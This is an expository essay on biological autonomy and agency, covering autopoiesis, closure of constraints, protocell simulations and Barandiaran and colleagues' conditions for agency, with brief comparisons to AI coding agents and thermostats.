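# Constitutive and interactive autonomy: agency as the self-regulation of a system's exchanges with its environment

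## What autonomy means for an organism and for a machine

In the philosophy of biology, autonomy is a living thing's capacity to produce and maintain itself, and to manage its exchanges with its surroundings so that it can keep doing so. Engineers use the same word for a machine that does a set task without continuous human direction. A bacterium foraging for sugar counts as autonomous in the biological sense, and a program that repairs software counts as autonomous in the engineering sense, but using the same word for both does not show that they have anything important in common.

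The bacterium tends to swim toward places with more sugar. It takes the sugar in through its membrane and breaks it down for energy and raw material, which it uses to rebuild the membrane, the enzymes that break down the sugar and the motors that drive its swimming. The program is an AI agent, in which a trained model pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result before choosing the next. When it gets a bug report, it opens the relevant files, changes a few lines, runs the tests and tries another change if any fail. It may do this for hours with nobody watching. But people supply the electricity, replace broken disks and decide whether the program will still run next month. Failing to fix the bug leaves the program itself unchanged, whereas a bacterium that keeps failing to find food dies.

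*A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) collects many of the definitions computer scientists have given for software agents. One describes systems that achieve the goals they were designed for by sensing and acting in a complex environment. In another, the agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Tosic and Agha propose a graded scheme in which weak autonomous agency requires control over one's own state, reactivity and persistence, and strong autonomous agency also requires goal-orientation and initiative. Persistence is the closest of these criteria to what biologists mean by autonomy, but another of the collected definitions uses it only to distinguish an agent from a subroutine. None of these definitions requires a program to contribute to its own persistence.

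*Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) presents a chart of autonomous agents adapted from earlier work by Tom Froese and others. One axis represents how independent a system is of human help and how far it sets its own goals, which corresponds loosely to what roboticists call degree of autonomy. The other represents the organization by which a system maintains itself. A system without such organization stays at the bottom of the chart however high it scores on the first axis, and the code-repairing program would presumably be placed there.

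Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno, two philosophers at the University of the Basque Country, think it matters a great deal that an organism's self-maintenance underlies its dealings with the world. A robot steered by remote control may avoid every obstacle, but Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) argue in *Adaptivity* that the adaptivity lies in the person at the controls. A thermostat has no operator, yet its designers and users still decide which temperature counts as correct. A coding agent fits neither case well. Nobody steers it from moment to moment, and it may set itself intermediate goals that no human thought of, but someone else gave it the task and the tests. This leaves open whether a system that does not maintain itself can regulate its exchanges with its environment on its own account.

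Several biologists doubt that machines can be autonomous agents. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, think this unlikely and attribute the apparent agency of machines to the people who made them. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, holds that autonomous agency needs both a closed, self-maintaining organization and a goal embodied in the system, and that only organisms have so far shown both. This leaves open the possibility that a different kind of machine could be an agent. There is also a risk of settling the question by definition, because making self-maintenance part of the meaning of "agent" excludes machines that do not maintain themselves without revealing anything new about them.

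### A rock, a candle flame and a cell

The biological sense of autonomy depends on a distinction between two ways that things persist. A rock persists because chemical bonds hold its minerals together. It needs nothing from its surroundings and stays as it is until some force breaks those bonds. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) calls such things conservative structures and argues that they are poor candidates for agency because they can perform no work and, left alone, generate no varying internal states.

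A candle flame is a far-from-equilibrium system, one that exists only while matter and energy flow through it. It goes out without wax vapour or oxygen, but while it burns it helps supply both, since its heat melts and vaporizes more wax and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen from below. Whirlpools, hurricanes and the rolling cells of liquid that form in a shallow layer heated from underneath also last in this way. Physicists call such systems dissipative structures.

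A flame can recover from a disturbance. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, give the example of a small puff of air, after which the flame's temperature climbs back and the upward flow resumes. They consider this a reaction, not an action. They also discuss the stricter view of the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, for whom active compensation requires a selection between alternatives. A tree that bends in the wind and springs back has compensated for a disturbance, but physical law fixed each of its states from the one before, as it did for the flame.

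A cell is far from equilibrium, like a flame or a tornado, but it controls some of the conditions on which it depends. A flame burns on a wick that a candle maker put there, and a tornado vanishes when the weather changes. A cell pumps ions across its membrane, and without this pumping, water would flow in and the cell would burst. The pumps run on energy from the cell's metabolism, its network of chemical reactions, and those reactions keep up their proper rates only at concentrations that the pumps help to maintain.

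According to Barandiaran, chemistry permits this and heated liquid does not because molecules are themselves small conservative structures with definite shapes. One molecule speeds up a certain reaction and another blocks a passage, so the parts of a living cell can contribute to its upkeep in different ways. In a convection cell, every molecule does much the same as its neighbours. He does not claim a sharp border between the two kinds of system. The largest thunderstorms, and the travelling spots that appear in some chemical mixtures, have distinguishable parts and some individual history, but they are short-lived and adapt little.

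Soto and Sonnenschein also distinguish organisms by their origin. A flame appears wherever the conditions are right, while every organism comes from an earlier one. This is true of all known life, but origin is a weaker reason to exclude machines, because a cell assembled from scratch in a laboratory would have no parent and would still have to pump ions to stay alive.

A computer persists mostly as a rock does. A server left switched off in a cupboard for a year will still have its structure intact. Frozen bacteria and bacterial spores complicate the comparison, since both can last for years with almost no metabolism and then revive. A foraging bacterium, though, depends on its metabolism to keep its membrane and enzymes in repair. A running program needs a constant flow of electricity, much as a flame needs fuel. This doesn't make it like a cell, because its organization stays in storage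 whether or not the current flows, and people supply the current. Barandiaran sets robots aside for a similar reason: they can channel energy and change their surroundings, but they depend on humans for their design and continued existence.

### Autopoiesis and what it leaves out

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, to describe how a cell maintains itself. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary. The components interact to regenerate the network that produced them, and they also mark it off as a distinct thing in space. A car factory is not autopoietic because it produces cars rather than the factory itself.

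Barandiaran gives a schematic protocell, a simple precursor of the living cell, that shows the circle at its smallest. It has three reactions:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is a molecule that assembles with others of its kind into a membrane. Over its three steps, one turn of the cycle consumes one molecule of F and leaves one extra A, one W and one M. The cycle thus makes more of the substance that starts it and the membrane that keeps its ingredients together. The reactions must produce M fast enough to replace what decays, and the membrane must admit F slowly enough that the protocell does not burst but quickly enough that the cycle does not stop. Barandiaran and others derive norms from such requirements. A rate can be right or wrong for the protocell because the protocell ceases to exist at the wrong one.

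Maturana and Varela described the relation between an autopoietic system and its surroundings as structural coupling. On their view, an outside event perturbs the system, but the system's own structure determines the change that results. Over a history of such encounters, the system and its surroundings come to fit each other. The system stays autopoietic as long as it can compensate for the perturbations or accommodate them.

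Barandiaran and Moreno object that this picture presents the environment mainly as a source of trouble. A far-from-equilibrium system depends for its existence on a flow of matter and energy from its surroundings, which makes it, in their phrase, thermodynamically "hungry". Taking in food, pumping ions and breathing are therefore part of what makes the system the thing it is, and a theory should not first define the system and then couple it to a world. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez argue similarly that if only preserving the internal circle matters, an organism's actions on its environment become side effects of self-production, even though many of those actions have the specific function of controlling what comes in and goes out.

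A network that makes its own components needs raw materials. This is compatible with the idea of autopoiesis, but the definition has no term for raw materials and sets no condition on how F gets inside the network. Getting F inside is most of what a foraging bacterium does, so the objection seems fair as a criticism of what the theory explains, though not of its consistency.

The objection also bears on machines, because it ties self-maintenance closely to interaction. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) call the distinction between the two "entirely conceptual" in the simplest living systems, because a bacterium's sensing and moving are metabolic processes like the rest, running on the same principles and the same material transformations. They add that the two begin to separate in one line of evolution, connected with increasing body size. This leaves open whether a machine could interact autonomously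 without maintaining itself at all.

### The lineage and its vocabulary

In 1979 Varela widened the idea by equating autonomy with organizational closure, in which processes depend on one another for their own generation and together make up a recognizable unit. This definition is not limited to chemistry. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno returned to chemistry in 2004 with basic autonomy, their term for a self-producing network of reactions that controls some of its own boundary conditions. Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker put more emphasis on behavior. Vernon and colleagues report that the pair define autonomy as the organization that lets living creatures manage their interactions with the world so as to remain viable. Mark Bickhard distinguished self-maintenance, which even a flame achieves, from recursive self-maintenance, in which a system switches between ways of maintaining itself as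 conditions change.

Moreno and Matteo Mossio drew on much of this work in their book *Biological Autonomy* (2015). According to Winning and Bechtel's *Review of Biological Autonomy* (2016), the book departs from Maturana and Varela in two main ways. First, closure holds among constraints, the structures that channel processes, while the processes themselves remain open to the environment. Second, interaction is a dimension of autonomy alongside self-production, so an organism must also promote "the conditions of its own existence through its interaction with the environment". Moreno and Mossio call this interactive dimension agency.

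The tradition has two branches today, which Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) call organizationism and enactivism. They compare the organizationist attitude to purpose in nature with Kant's, and the enactivist attitude with Hegel's. Moreno and Mossio's book is organizationist. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who added adaptivity to the theory of autopoiesis, is a leading enactivist. Barandiaran has worked with people from both branches.

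So many writers have used this vocabulary that its meanings have drifted, and "constitutive" causes the most trouble. Barandiaran and Moreno divide an organism's activity into constructive processes, which produce its components, and interactive processes, which control its exchanges. They count both as constitutive, in keeping with their view that a hungry system exists through its exchanges. Later texts usually reserve "constitutive" for the constructive processes, though Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez already used it that way in an article from 2008, the same year as Barandiaran and Moreno's.

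| Work | Producing and maintaining the system | Managing its exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and Moreno | constructive processes | interactive processes (both kinds "constitutive") |
| Moreno and colleagues | constitutive processes | interactive processes |
| Vernon and colleagues | constitutive autonomy | behavioural autonomy |
| Moreno and Mossio's book | constitutive dimension | interactive dimension, or agency |

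"Behavioural autonomy" needs particular care because it combines independence from human help, which a coding agent can have to a high degree, with setting one's own goals, which is the point in dispute. "Closure" needs care too, because Varela's "organizational closure" became "operational closure" in later writings, and some authors now use the two terms for different things.

From here on, constitutive autonomy means a system's capacity to produce and maintain the organization that makes it the system it is. Interactive autonomy means a system's capacity to regulate its exchanges with its environment by its own norms, which are standards of success that its own organization fixes and no designer, user or observer supplies. Engineering autonomy means a machine's capacity to do a set task without continuous human direction. Moreno and Mossio's formula requires a system to promote its own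 existence, which immediately excludes any system that does nothing to maintain itself. The definition of interactive autonomy here omits self-maintenance to leave open whether a system's own norms can have any other source. Whatever the answer, "AI agent" remains the ordinary name for a kind of program.

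## How a system maintains its own constitution

In the water cycle, seawater evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, and each stage supplies the next. Constitutive autonomy must therefore mean more than a system's activity feeding back into itself, because the water cycle does that too. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that the theory of autopoiesis does not explain how a cell differs from such natural cycles, or how an organism can be open to matter and energy yet closed in its organization. Their answer uses the same distinction as Moreno and Mossio's book, between open processes and the closed set of constraints that channels them.

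Montévil and Mossio take the idea partly from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued in 1991 that an organism is "closed to efficient causation". He meant that whatever acts on an organism's materials, rather than being one of them, is itself a product of the organism. Montévil and Mossio find this too abstract to apply, because biologists can't use it to identify the efficient causes in an actual cell.

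### Constraints, dependence and closure

Take a process in which A becomes B over a characteristic time τ. A structure C is a constraint on that process, at that timescale, if it meets two conditions:

1. The process runs differently with C acting on it than without C, as far as B is concerned.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process, at the timescale τ.

An enzyme is a constraint on a reaction because it speeds the reaction up and comes out of it unchanged. It changes briefly when it binds to its target, and it breaks down over much longer periods, so it is a constraint only at the timescale of the reaction. Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen in the same sense. They keep their shape while blood circulates, although the body grows new vessels over longer periods. Something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and the time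 that process takes.

A constraint does not supply energy or matter to the process it channels. Montévil and Mossio argue that this is true even of the heart, which pushes the blood, because the energy comes from chemical stores in the heart muscle that each beat runs down. The constraint is the heart's architecture (its fibres, chambers and electrical pathways), which turns chemical energy into motion and is much the same after the beat as before. Constraints also don't usually make possible something that physics would otherwise forbid. A reaction might still happen without its enzyme, but it could take centuries, which is too slow to be useful to a cell.

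Constraints wear out, so they have to be repaired or replaced. One constraint depends on another when the second channels a process that produces or repairs the features the first needs to function. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, build an enzyme by following a strand of messenger RNA. Neither the ribosomes nor the RNA is used up in the process, so the enzyme depends on both as constraints. The dependence is direct if no later process contributes to the feature in question. The number of copies of an enzyme depends directly on the RNA, but the enzyme's shape depends on it only indirectly, because a new protein chain still has to fold, often with the help of other proteins.

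A set of constraints is closed if it meets three conditions:

1. Each constraint depends directly on at least one other in the set.
2. Each constraint helps, directly or indirectly, to maintain at least one other in the set.
3. The set does not split into two sets that are each closed.

Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with five constraints. Three of them maintain one another. A fourth acts on those three from outside, and the three produce a fifth that does not help maintain them. Only the first three make up the closed system.

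They also point out that closure has to span several timescales. This can be shown for a single ring of constraints, in which each constraint acts on a timescale *s* and its neighbour restores it on a timescale *d*. Each constraint's *d* is its neighbour's *s*, so the differences *s* − *d* add up to zero around the ring. They cannot all be zero, because a structure that changed as fast as the process it channelled would not constrain it. Some are therefore negative and others positive, which means that some constraints act faster than the cell replaces them, as most enzymes do, and others act more slowly. Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that governs the hardening of bone, is one of the slower ones, because the body makes the enzyme faster than the bone hardens.

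Closure also requires more than feedback. *The Triadic Principle of Biology*, a 2026 paper on functional closure, argues that two things that influence each other are closed only if together they produce and maintain the constraints that let them operate. A thermostat and a heater influence each other, but neither repairs the other.

### A cell with three constraints

A simplified model of a cell has only a membrane, an enzyme and an ion pump. A real cell has thousands of kinds of protein, so "enzyme" here stands for all the machinery that breaks down food and makes lipids and proteins.

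| Constraint | What it channels | What wears it out | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | the movement of molecules in and out | damage to its lipids and their loss to the water outside | the enzyme, which makes new lipids |
| Enzyme | the reactions that turn food into usable energy, lipids and proteins | unfolding and chemical damage | existing copies make new ones, which fold properly only at the salt concentrations the pump maintains |
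| Ion pump | the use of chemical energy to move ions against their gradient | the same damage as any protein | the enzyme, which makes its parts, and the membrane, in which those parts take their working shape |

The enzyme maintains the membrane, the membrane helps to maintain the pump, and the pump helps to maintain the enzyme. Only the three together form a closed loop. Food is not part of the loop, because the cell uses it up. The pump's reaction also consumes ATP, the molecule that carries energy from the enzyme to the pump, so ATP is not a constraint on that reaction. But Montévil and Mossio count it as a constraint on the whole transfer of energy, which leaves it unchanged. The three-constraint cell omits ATP only to keep the example small.

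Suppose a poison stops the pump. Ions leak in through the membrane. Proteins and other large molecules cannot get out, so the total concentration of dissolved matter inside rises above that outside, and water enters. The cell swells. The membrane can stretch only a little before it tears, and the enzyme cannot make lipids fast enough to keep up, especially since new copies of the enzyme must fold in the wrong salt conditions. When the membrane tears, the enzymes and their half-finished products drift apart. Some enzymes still work, but the ingredients they need no longer come together, and any lipid they make floats away. A stiff outer wall, such as bacteria and plants have, would delay the bursting but would not restore the salt balance.

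Removing the enzyme leads to the same result more slowly. The membrane and the pump still work, and the pump runs until the stored energy is gone. Then the ions leak in and the swelling begins. In both cases, the failure of one constraint destroys others that were working. Montévil and Mossio contrast this with a computer, whose components do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart.

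### The cycle of work and constraints

The pump and the machinery that builds proteins both have to do work. The chemist Peter Atkins described work as the constrained release of energy. Hot gas in a cylinder pushes a piston because the cylinder leaves it only one way to expand, whereas the same gas in the open spreads out and cools. But it took work to make the cylinder. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman saw that a cell has to produce both the work and the constraints through its own activity, because it needs constraints to direct energy into work and has to do work to build them.

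Kauffman's *Answering Schrödinger's "What Is Life?"* (2020) reduces the cycle to three steps. Process 1, under constraint A, builds constraint B; process 2, under B, builds C; and process 3, under C, builds A. A car also does work, but people made the cylinders and pistons that direct its energy. In the three-constraint cell, the enzyme releases the energy in food a little at a time and stores part of it in a form the pump can use. The pump uses that energy to maintain the conditions in which the cell can make more enzyme.

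A living cell starts this cycle with a membrane and enzymes inherited from its parent. Without inherited constraints, it may seem that the cycle could never start, since the first constraint would need work that only constraints make possible. How the first cells got theirs is a question about the origin of life, which the definition of closure does not answer.

A candle flame has a cycle of processes without this cycle of constraints. The wick is a constraint because it keeps its shape while drawing up molten wax, but the flame slowly burns it away and never makes another. The rising air is a better candidate, since the flame produces that current and the current brings in oxygen. But the current is a single pattern, and the flame makes no other constraint for it to depend on. In a hurricane, moist air rises, its vapour condenses, and the released heat draws in more moist air, but the storm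 does nothing to maintain the warm sea beneath it. Both lack what Corti (2022), in *The 'Is' and the 'Ought' of the Animal Organism*, following earlier writers, calls organizational differentiation. A differentiated system has distinct parts in distinct places, and it generates some of them itself.

Sources differ in how confidently they deny closure of constraints to non-living systems. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) accepts that candles and tornadoes close a loop of processes and claims only that they do not "necessarily" close one of constraints. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) think closure outside biology is highly unlikely, but acknowledge that it is still controversial whether dissipative structures have some simpler form of self-determination. Rivers seem to merit the same caution.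 A river's bed steers the water that carves it, so the flow maintains its own constraint. One constraint is too few for closure, but a river comes close when a sandbar and a bank each steer the current that shapes the other.

### What protocell models have found

*Template-Based Catalysis and the Emergence of Collectively Autocatalytic Systems*, a 2026 paper on protocells, notes that nobody has yet observed a viable one. Much of the evidence on how self-maintaining systems might first have formed therefore comes from simulation.

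Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli (2008), in *On the way towards 'basic autonomous agents'*, simulated a droplet of water inside a lipid membrane. A cycle of reactions in the droplet took in an energy-rich nutrient and gave off waste. It also made lipids, which joined the membrane, and amino acids, which linked into short chains called peptides. Peptides of 20 amino acids could span the membrane. The program chose each reaction at random, weighted by the concentrations of the ingredients, and after every step it let water in or out until the concentrations inside and outside matched.

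The fate of a cell depended on the ratio

Φ = S / ∛(36πV²)

where S is the area of the membrane and V the volume inside. The denominator is the area of a sphere with that volume. At Φ = 1 the cell is a taut sphere, and any more water bursts it. At Φ = ∛2, about 1.26, it has exactly enough membrane to enclose two spheres of half the volume, and it divides. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli allowed a tolerance of 10 per cent at each end, so by default a cell stayed whole between 0.9 and 1.386.

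In the first set of runs, the peptides only took up space in the membrane, and the cell's fate depended on how fast waste could escape. When the membrane's permeability to waste was below about 40 in the model's units, waste built up, drew in water and burst the cell. At 200, the original cell divided seven times and settled to a steady size. Changing the permeability to the nutrient only made the first division earlier or later. In the second set, the peptides made the membrane more elastic or more rigid. Elastic cells survived at slightly lower permeabilities to waste, while rigid cells needed higher ones and divided sooner.

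The third set came closest to a closure of constraints. The bare membrane now let almost no waste through, but the peptides formed channels that did. A cell survived if it made peptides quickly enough and the channels passed enough waste. The channels needed a membrane to sit in, the membrane needed the channels to keep from bursting, and both came from reactions that the membrane held together. The fastest-growing cells did not do best. But the programmers had fixed the reaction rates in advance, so the cell had no catalysts to maintain. The waste also flowed out passively, so the cell completed only part of Kauffman's cycle. It built constraints but did not use them to drive anything against a gradient. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli therefore doubt that the cell was acting at all, and they propose modelling a pump that works against a gradient next.

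Piedrafita, Monnard and colleagues (2017), in *Permeability-driven selection in a semi-empirical protocell model*, simulated a cell with catalysts that decay and a membrane based on laboratory measurements. They filled real vesicles with a fluorescent dye, timed its escape, and found that membranes mixing two kinds of lipid leaked more than membranes made mostly of one. In the simulation, the cell's chemistry made a new lipid that entered the membrane and changed its permeability. Over a wide range of settings, the cells grew and divided at a constant size, provided that the catalysts lasted reasonably well and nutrients could get in. The cells collapsed only when the membrane was several orders of magnitude less permeable to waste than to nutrients. These results are better evidence than those of the 2008 model that such self-maintenance can be robust, though the reaction networks were still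 hypothetical.

In this group's latest simulation, reported in *Modelling the prebiotic origins of regulation and agency in evolving protocell ecologies*, Shirt-Ediss, Ferrero-Fernández and colleagues (2025) assumed self-maintenance and studied what could evolve on top of it. They left out membrane physics and gave each protocell a fixed upkeep requirement. They supplied two nutrients that rose and fell in opposite phases. When the swings were slow, new variants arose fast enough for the population to keep up. When the swings were a hundred times faster, some lineages in two of the three ecologies evolved networks that switched a cell's uptake from one nutrient to the other within its lifetime, though only in bursts. In the third ecology, where the protocells could also compete for a nutrient, the community did not survive the faster swings.

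All these models start with much already in place. *Protocell Dynamics* (2025) argues that metabolism, genes and membrane are too unlikely to have depended on one another from the beginning, and that the first protocells could have taken ready-made lipids from their surroundings. If so, closure probably developed in stages, and there may be no definite answer to whether some of the intermediate systems were closed.

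### Where the system ends

In a modern organism, it should be clearer what belongs to the system. The constraints that maintain one another make up the system, and the others belong to its environment. A plant depends on sunlight and gravity but does nothing to maintain either, so both are part of its environment. An organism can therefore be constitutively autonomous while depending on things outside it.

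This boundary need not follow the skin. A spider's web channels flies, keeps its shape through a catch, and wears out. The web depends directly on the organs that spin it, and the spider's tissues depend indirectly on what the web catches, which is enough to meet the second condition. By the definition, the web appears to be part of the spider. A defender of closure could accept this, since the spider maintains the web, but most biologists would draw the boundary elsewhere.

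The heart and the lungs maintain each other, so a biologist who described only those two might call them a closed system. Montévil and Mossio therefore reserve closure for the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. This solves the problem for organs but creates another for organisms that live together. If two species of microbe cannot survive apart, the largest set includes both, and neither seems to be an individual.

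For such partners, Montévil and Mossio propose measuring how densely dependencies cluster in space. Let K(V) be the number of dependencies inside a volume V. As the volume expands from within one cell, K rises steeply, levels off just beyond the membrane, and rises again when the volume reaches the second cell. The boundary is where K levels off. They worked this out for a diagram of two schematic cells, not for real ones. The procedure also needs some prior idea of where the cells are, and it turns a yes-or-no property into a matter of degree.

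They treat the cells of an animal differently. A single cell in the wall of a blood vessel has a negligible effect on the flow of blood, so the cell fails the first condition for being a constraint on that flow. The tissue is the constraint, and each cell's own closure sits inside the larger closure of the body. On this view, closure identifies several nested individuals, and Mossio and Bich allow that symbioses and even ecosystems might qualify. The argument works only where single cells are dispensable. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has one excretory cell, and a worm that loses it fills with fluid and dies.

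Montévil and Mossio also consider a group of people, a band in which some members hunt and others cook. The members depend on one another, but Montévil and Mossio suggest that the band is not one closed system, because the meat passes through further processes before it maintains anyone's body, which makes the dependence on the hunters indirect. They admit that this needs a finer description, and they give no theoretical justification for requiring direct dependence. But nearly any dependence becomes indirect if one divides the process finely enough. In the three-constraint cell, a new lipid still has to enter the membrane after the enzyme has made it. If that counts as a separate step, the membrane no longer depends directly on the enzyme. One could reply that the enzyme still directly controls the amount of lipid, but by the same reasoning the hunters directly control the amount of meat.

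*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes to settle such cases by experiment. The investigator declares a boundary and a timescale in advance, interrupts a suspected constraint, and observes whether processes inside the boundary restore it, replace it or compensate for its loss. If the experimenter or a host has to supply the constraint, the claim of closure is weaker. The investigator then repeats the test with other boundaries and timescales and reports a profile of the evidence instead of a single verdict. The investigator still has to choose the boundaries, but repeating the test shows how much the result depends on that choice.

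Organisms also change while they maintain themselves. A caterpillar replaces many of its constraints as it becomes a butterfly, and Montévil and Mossio hold that closure persists even as the constraints that make it up are replaced. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) expresses a similar idea mathematically. If 𝒜 stands for the system's processes at a given moment and φ for its state, closure means that 𝒜(φ) = φ, so the processes regenerate the state, including the boundary that channels them. As the processes change, the system passes through a series of such closures. The equation alone would not exclude a steady flame, which also regenerates its own outline, so closure must still require several distinct constraints. Closure at two different times also does not establish that the same organism was present at both, so in *The Identity of Organisms in Scientific Practice* (2020),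 Montévil and Mossio combine the mutual dependence of an organism's parts with its history.

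## How a system regulates its exchanges with the environment

Closure helps biologists decide what belongs to an organism, but not which exchanges with the environment are the organism's own doing. A cell in a pond takes in water by osmosis, in which water moves toward the side with more dissolved matter, and the cell doesn't have to do anything for this to happen. The same cell uses energy to pump ions out. Both exchanges affect whether the cell survives, but only the pumping looks like something it does.

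In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed a way to draw this line. They began with definitions from robotics and artificial intelligence. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for example, calls anything an agent if it "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. Barandiaran and colleagues objected that perception, action and goals need explaining as much as agency does. They suggested that most of the definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment.

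They derive three conditions from this. Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its environment. Interactional asymmetry means that the system modulates its coupling with the environment, which is the influence they have on each other over time. Normativity means that the system modulates this coupling according to its own norms.

### Owned and accorded identity

Moreno and Barandiaran (2004) argue that a division between a system and its environment usually reflects somebody's point of view. A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a workplace for the person who uses them, but nothing in the objects binds them together. The parts of a clock do hold together, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on people who want to tell the time.

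The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1968 that organisms differ from artifacts in how they get their identity. People give an artifact its identity, which therefore depends on their memory and traditions. If a shipyard replaces every plank of a ship over the years, it is the same ship only because its owners and harbour officials still treat it as the same. An organism also replaces its material, but it does so itself, and this continuing activity makes it one individual. Jonas describes such an identity as "owned by, not loaned to its subject". An organism may need help from others to develop, but its unity does not depend on anyone recognizing it.

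Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that if an observer has to draw the boundary around an agent, something must draw the boundary around the observer, and the explanation never ends unless some system draws its own. This is a good reason to think that at least one system individuates itself, but a weaker reason to think that every agent must. A person who individuates herself could draw the boundary around a robot, and the explanation would end with her. But the robot's boundary would then depend on her purposes, and so would the difference between what the robot does and what happens to it. Barandiaran and colleagues think this is the usual situation with robots. A robot passes for an individual because its frame holds the parts together as they move, and because its designers judge the whole machine by its performance.

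### Energy, statistics and modulation

An agent must contribute something to its exchanges with the environment that the environment does not. Kauffman, and later Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, looked for this contribution in the work a system does with the energy it gathers. A cell does such work when it pumps ions against a gradient, but not when it bursts from osmosis.

A gliding bird is harder to classify. The wind supplies most of the energy, but the bird steers with slight wing movements, and these explain why it reaches a particular branch. To say that the bird's small contribution matters more than the wind's, one needs some notion of cause other than energy.

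Another approach measures statistical influence, for instance by testing whether changes inside the system predict later changes outside it. Such measures usually assume that the statistics stay constant over time and that relationships are close to linear. Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold in most cases of interest. They also compare a person who dives off a cliff into the sea with a person who falls. Gravity and air resistance govern both descents, and the physical difference lies almost entirely in the split second before. They concede that a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls might reveal this difference. The example is therefore a stronger objection to using these measures in practice than to the idea behind them.

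Their own proposal requires less than causation. It requires that the system at times change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p ⊂ Q

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment.
- dS/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which those states change.
- F and G are the functions that give these rates. Both depend on S and E together.
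- Q is the set of conditions and constraints on the coupling, including constraints inside the agent and inside the environment.
- p is the part of Q that the agent changes, and Δp is the change.
- H is the function that gives this change from the agent's state, and T is the interval of time over which it applies.

The equations for dS/dt and dE/dt are symmetric between agent and environment. Only the equation for Δp distinguishes the agent, because E does not appear in it. The environment can still influence p through S, as when a diver sees a wave and waits.

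For the diver, S includes her posture and the tension in her muscles, while E includes the cliff, the air and the sea. As she stands at the edge, Q includes the support of the ground. Over the short interval T, her leg muscles contract, which changes S, and she leaves the ground. This loss of support is Δp. From then on, F and G describe a body in free fall, and she has little control over the result. The same contraction on a flat beach would produce a hop, so its effect also depends on the parts of Q that she does not change. For the gliding bird, p would include the angle of the wings, which determines how the wind moves it.

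Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to modulate its coupling systematically and repeatedly, but not all the time. In an extreme case, the agent might only be able to halt the coupling. The environment may also change p by accident, as when a stone gives way under someone's foot.

These equations do not distinguish every dive from every fall. A hiker who walks off the edge while looking at a map also removes the ground's support by her own movements. Unlike the diver, she did not move in order to fall, but the equations contain no term for the purpose of a movement.

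### Norms and five cases

An agent can fail because some norm makes its actions right or wrong, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues call a modulation a regulation when the system makes it to satisfy a norm. For simple agents, they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. They apply the three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Is the norm its own? | Is it an agent here? |
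|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell during passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming under the influence of its metabolism | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A system counts as an agent in particular interactions. A person with Parkinson's disease, for example, is not an agent with respect to the tremor but is one when reaching for a cup.

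The gas fails at the start because the container, rather than the gas, sets its limits. The cell fails because, while water flows in, it is not changing the membrane or anything else that governs the flow, so Δp is zero in Barandiaran and colleagues' equations. This is a better reason than their description of passive osmosis as physically unconstrained and not caused by the cell's organization, because the cell made the membrane, and the membrane's permeability affects how fast water enters.

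Neither the tremor nor the kitten is an example of agency, but for different reasons. The person's own body produces the tremor, but no norm governs it. Warming the kitten does satisfy a norm set by its body, since a kitten that gets too cold dies, but the mother cat moves it. The case would be different if the kitten crawled toward its mother, because it would then be moving itself.

The column about norms covers both whether a system has a relevant norm and whether it acts by that norm, and these questions can have different answers. The kitten passes because the warmth meets a norm that its own body sets. By that standard, one could say that a tremor also falls under the body's norms and violates them, since it makes a cup hard to hold. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude the tremor because no norm directs the movement. But no norm of the kitten's directs the mother's movements either,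 so the table would be more consistent if it separated the two questions. The final verdicts would stay the same.

The table has no row for a system that modulates its coupling with the environment by its own norms without being an individual. Barandiaran and colleagues think no such system could exist, because without an individual there is nothing for the norms or the modulation to belong to. Even social norms, which arise outside a person, become that person's own only when the person adopts them and can succeed or fail by them. This argument matters most for machines, because it rules out interactive autonomy without individuality before anyone has examined a particular machine.

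### The full definition

The three conditions describe what an agent must be like without describing what kind of organization would produce it. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add a definition that they call generative. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if it meets both of these requirements:

1. S is an open autonomous system in E.
   - S is a network of processes. Each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would tend to run down or stop if isolated from the network.
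   - E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
   - S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively.
   - S alters the constraints that determine the coupling.
   - The alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that constitute S.

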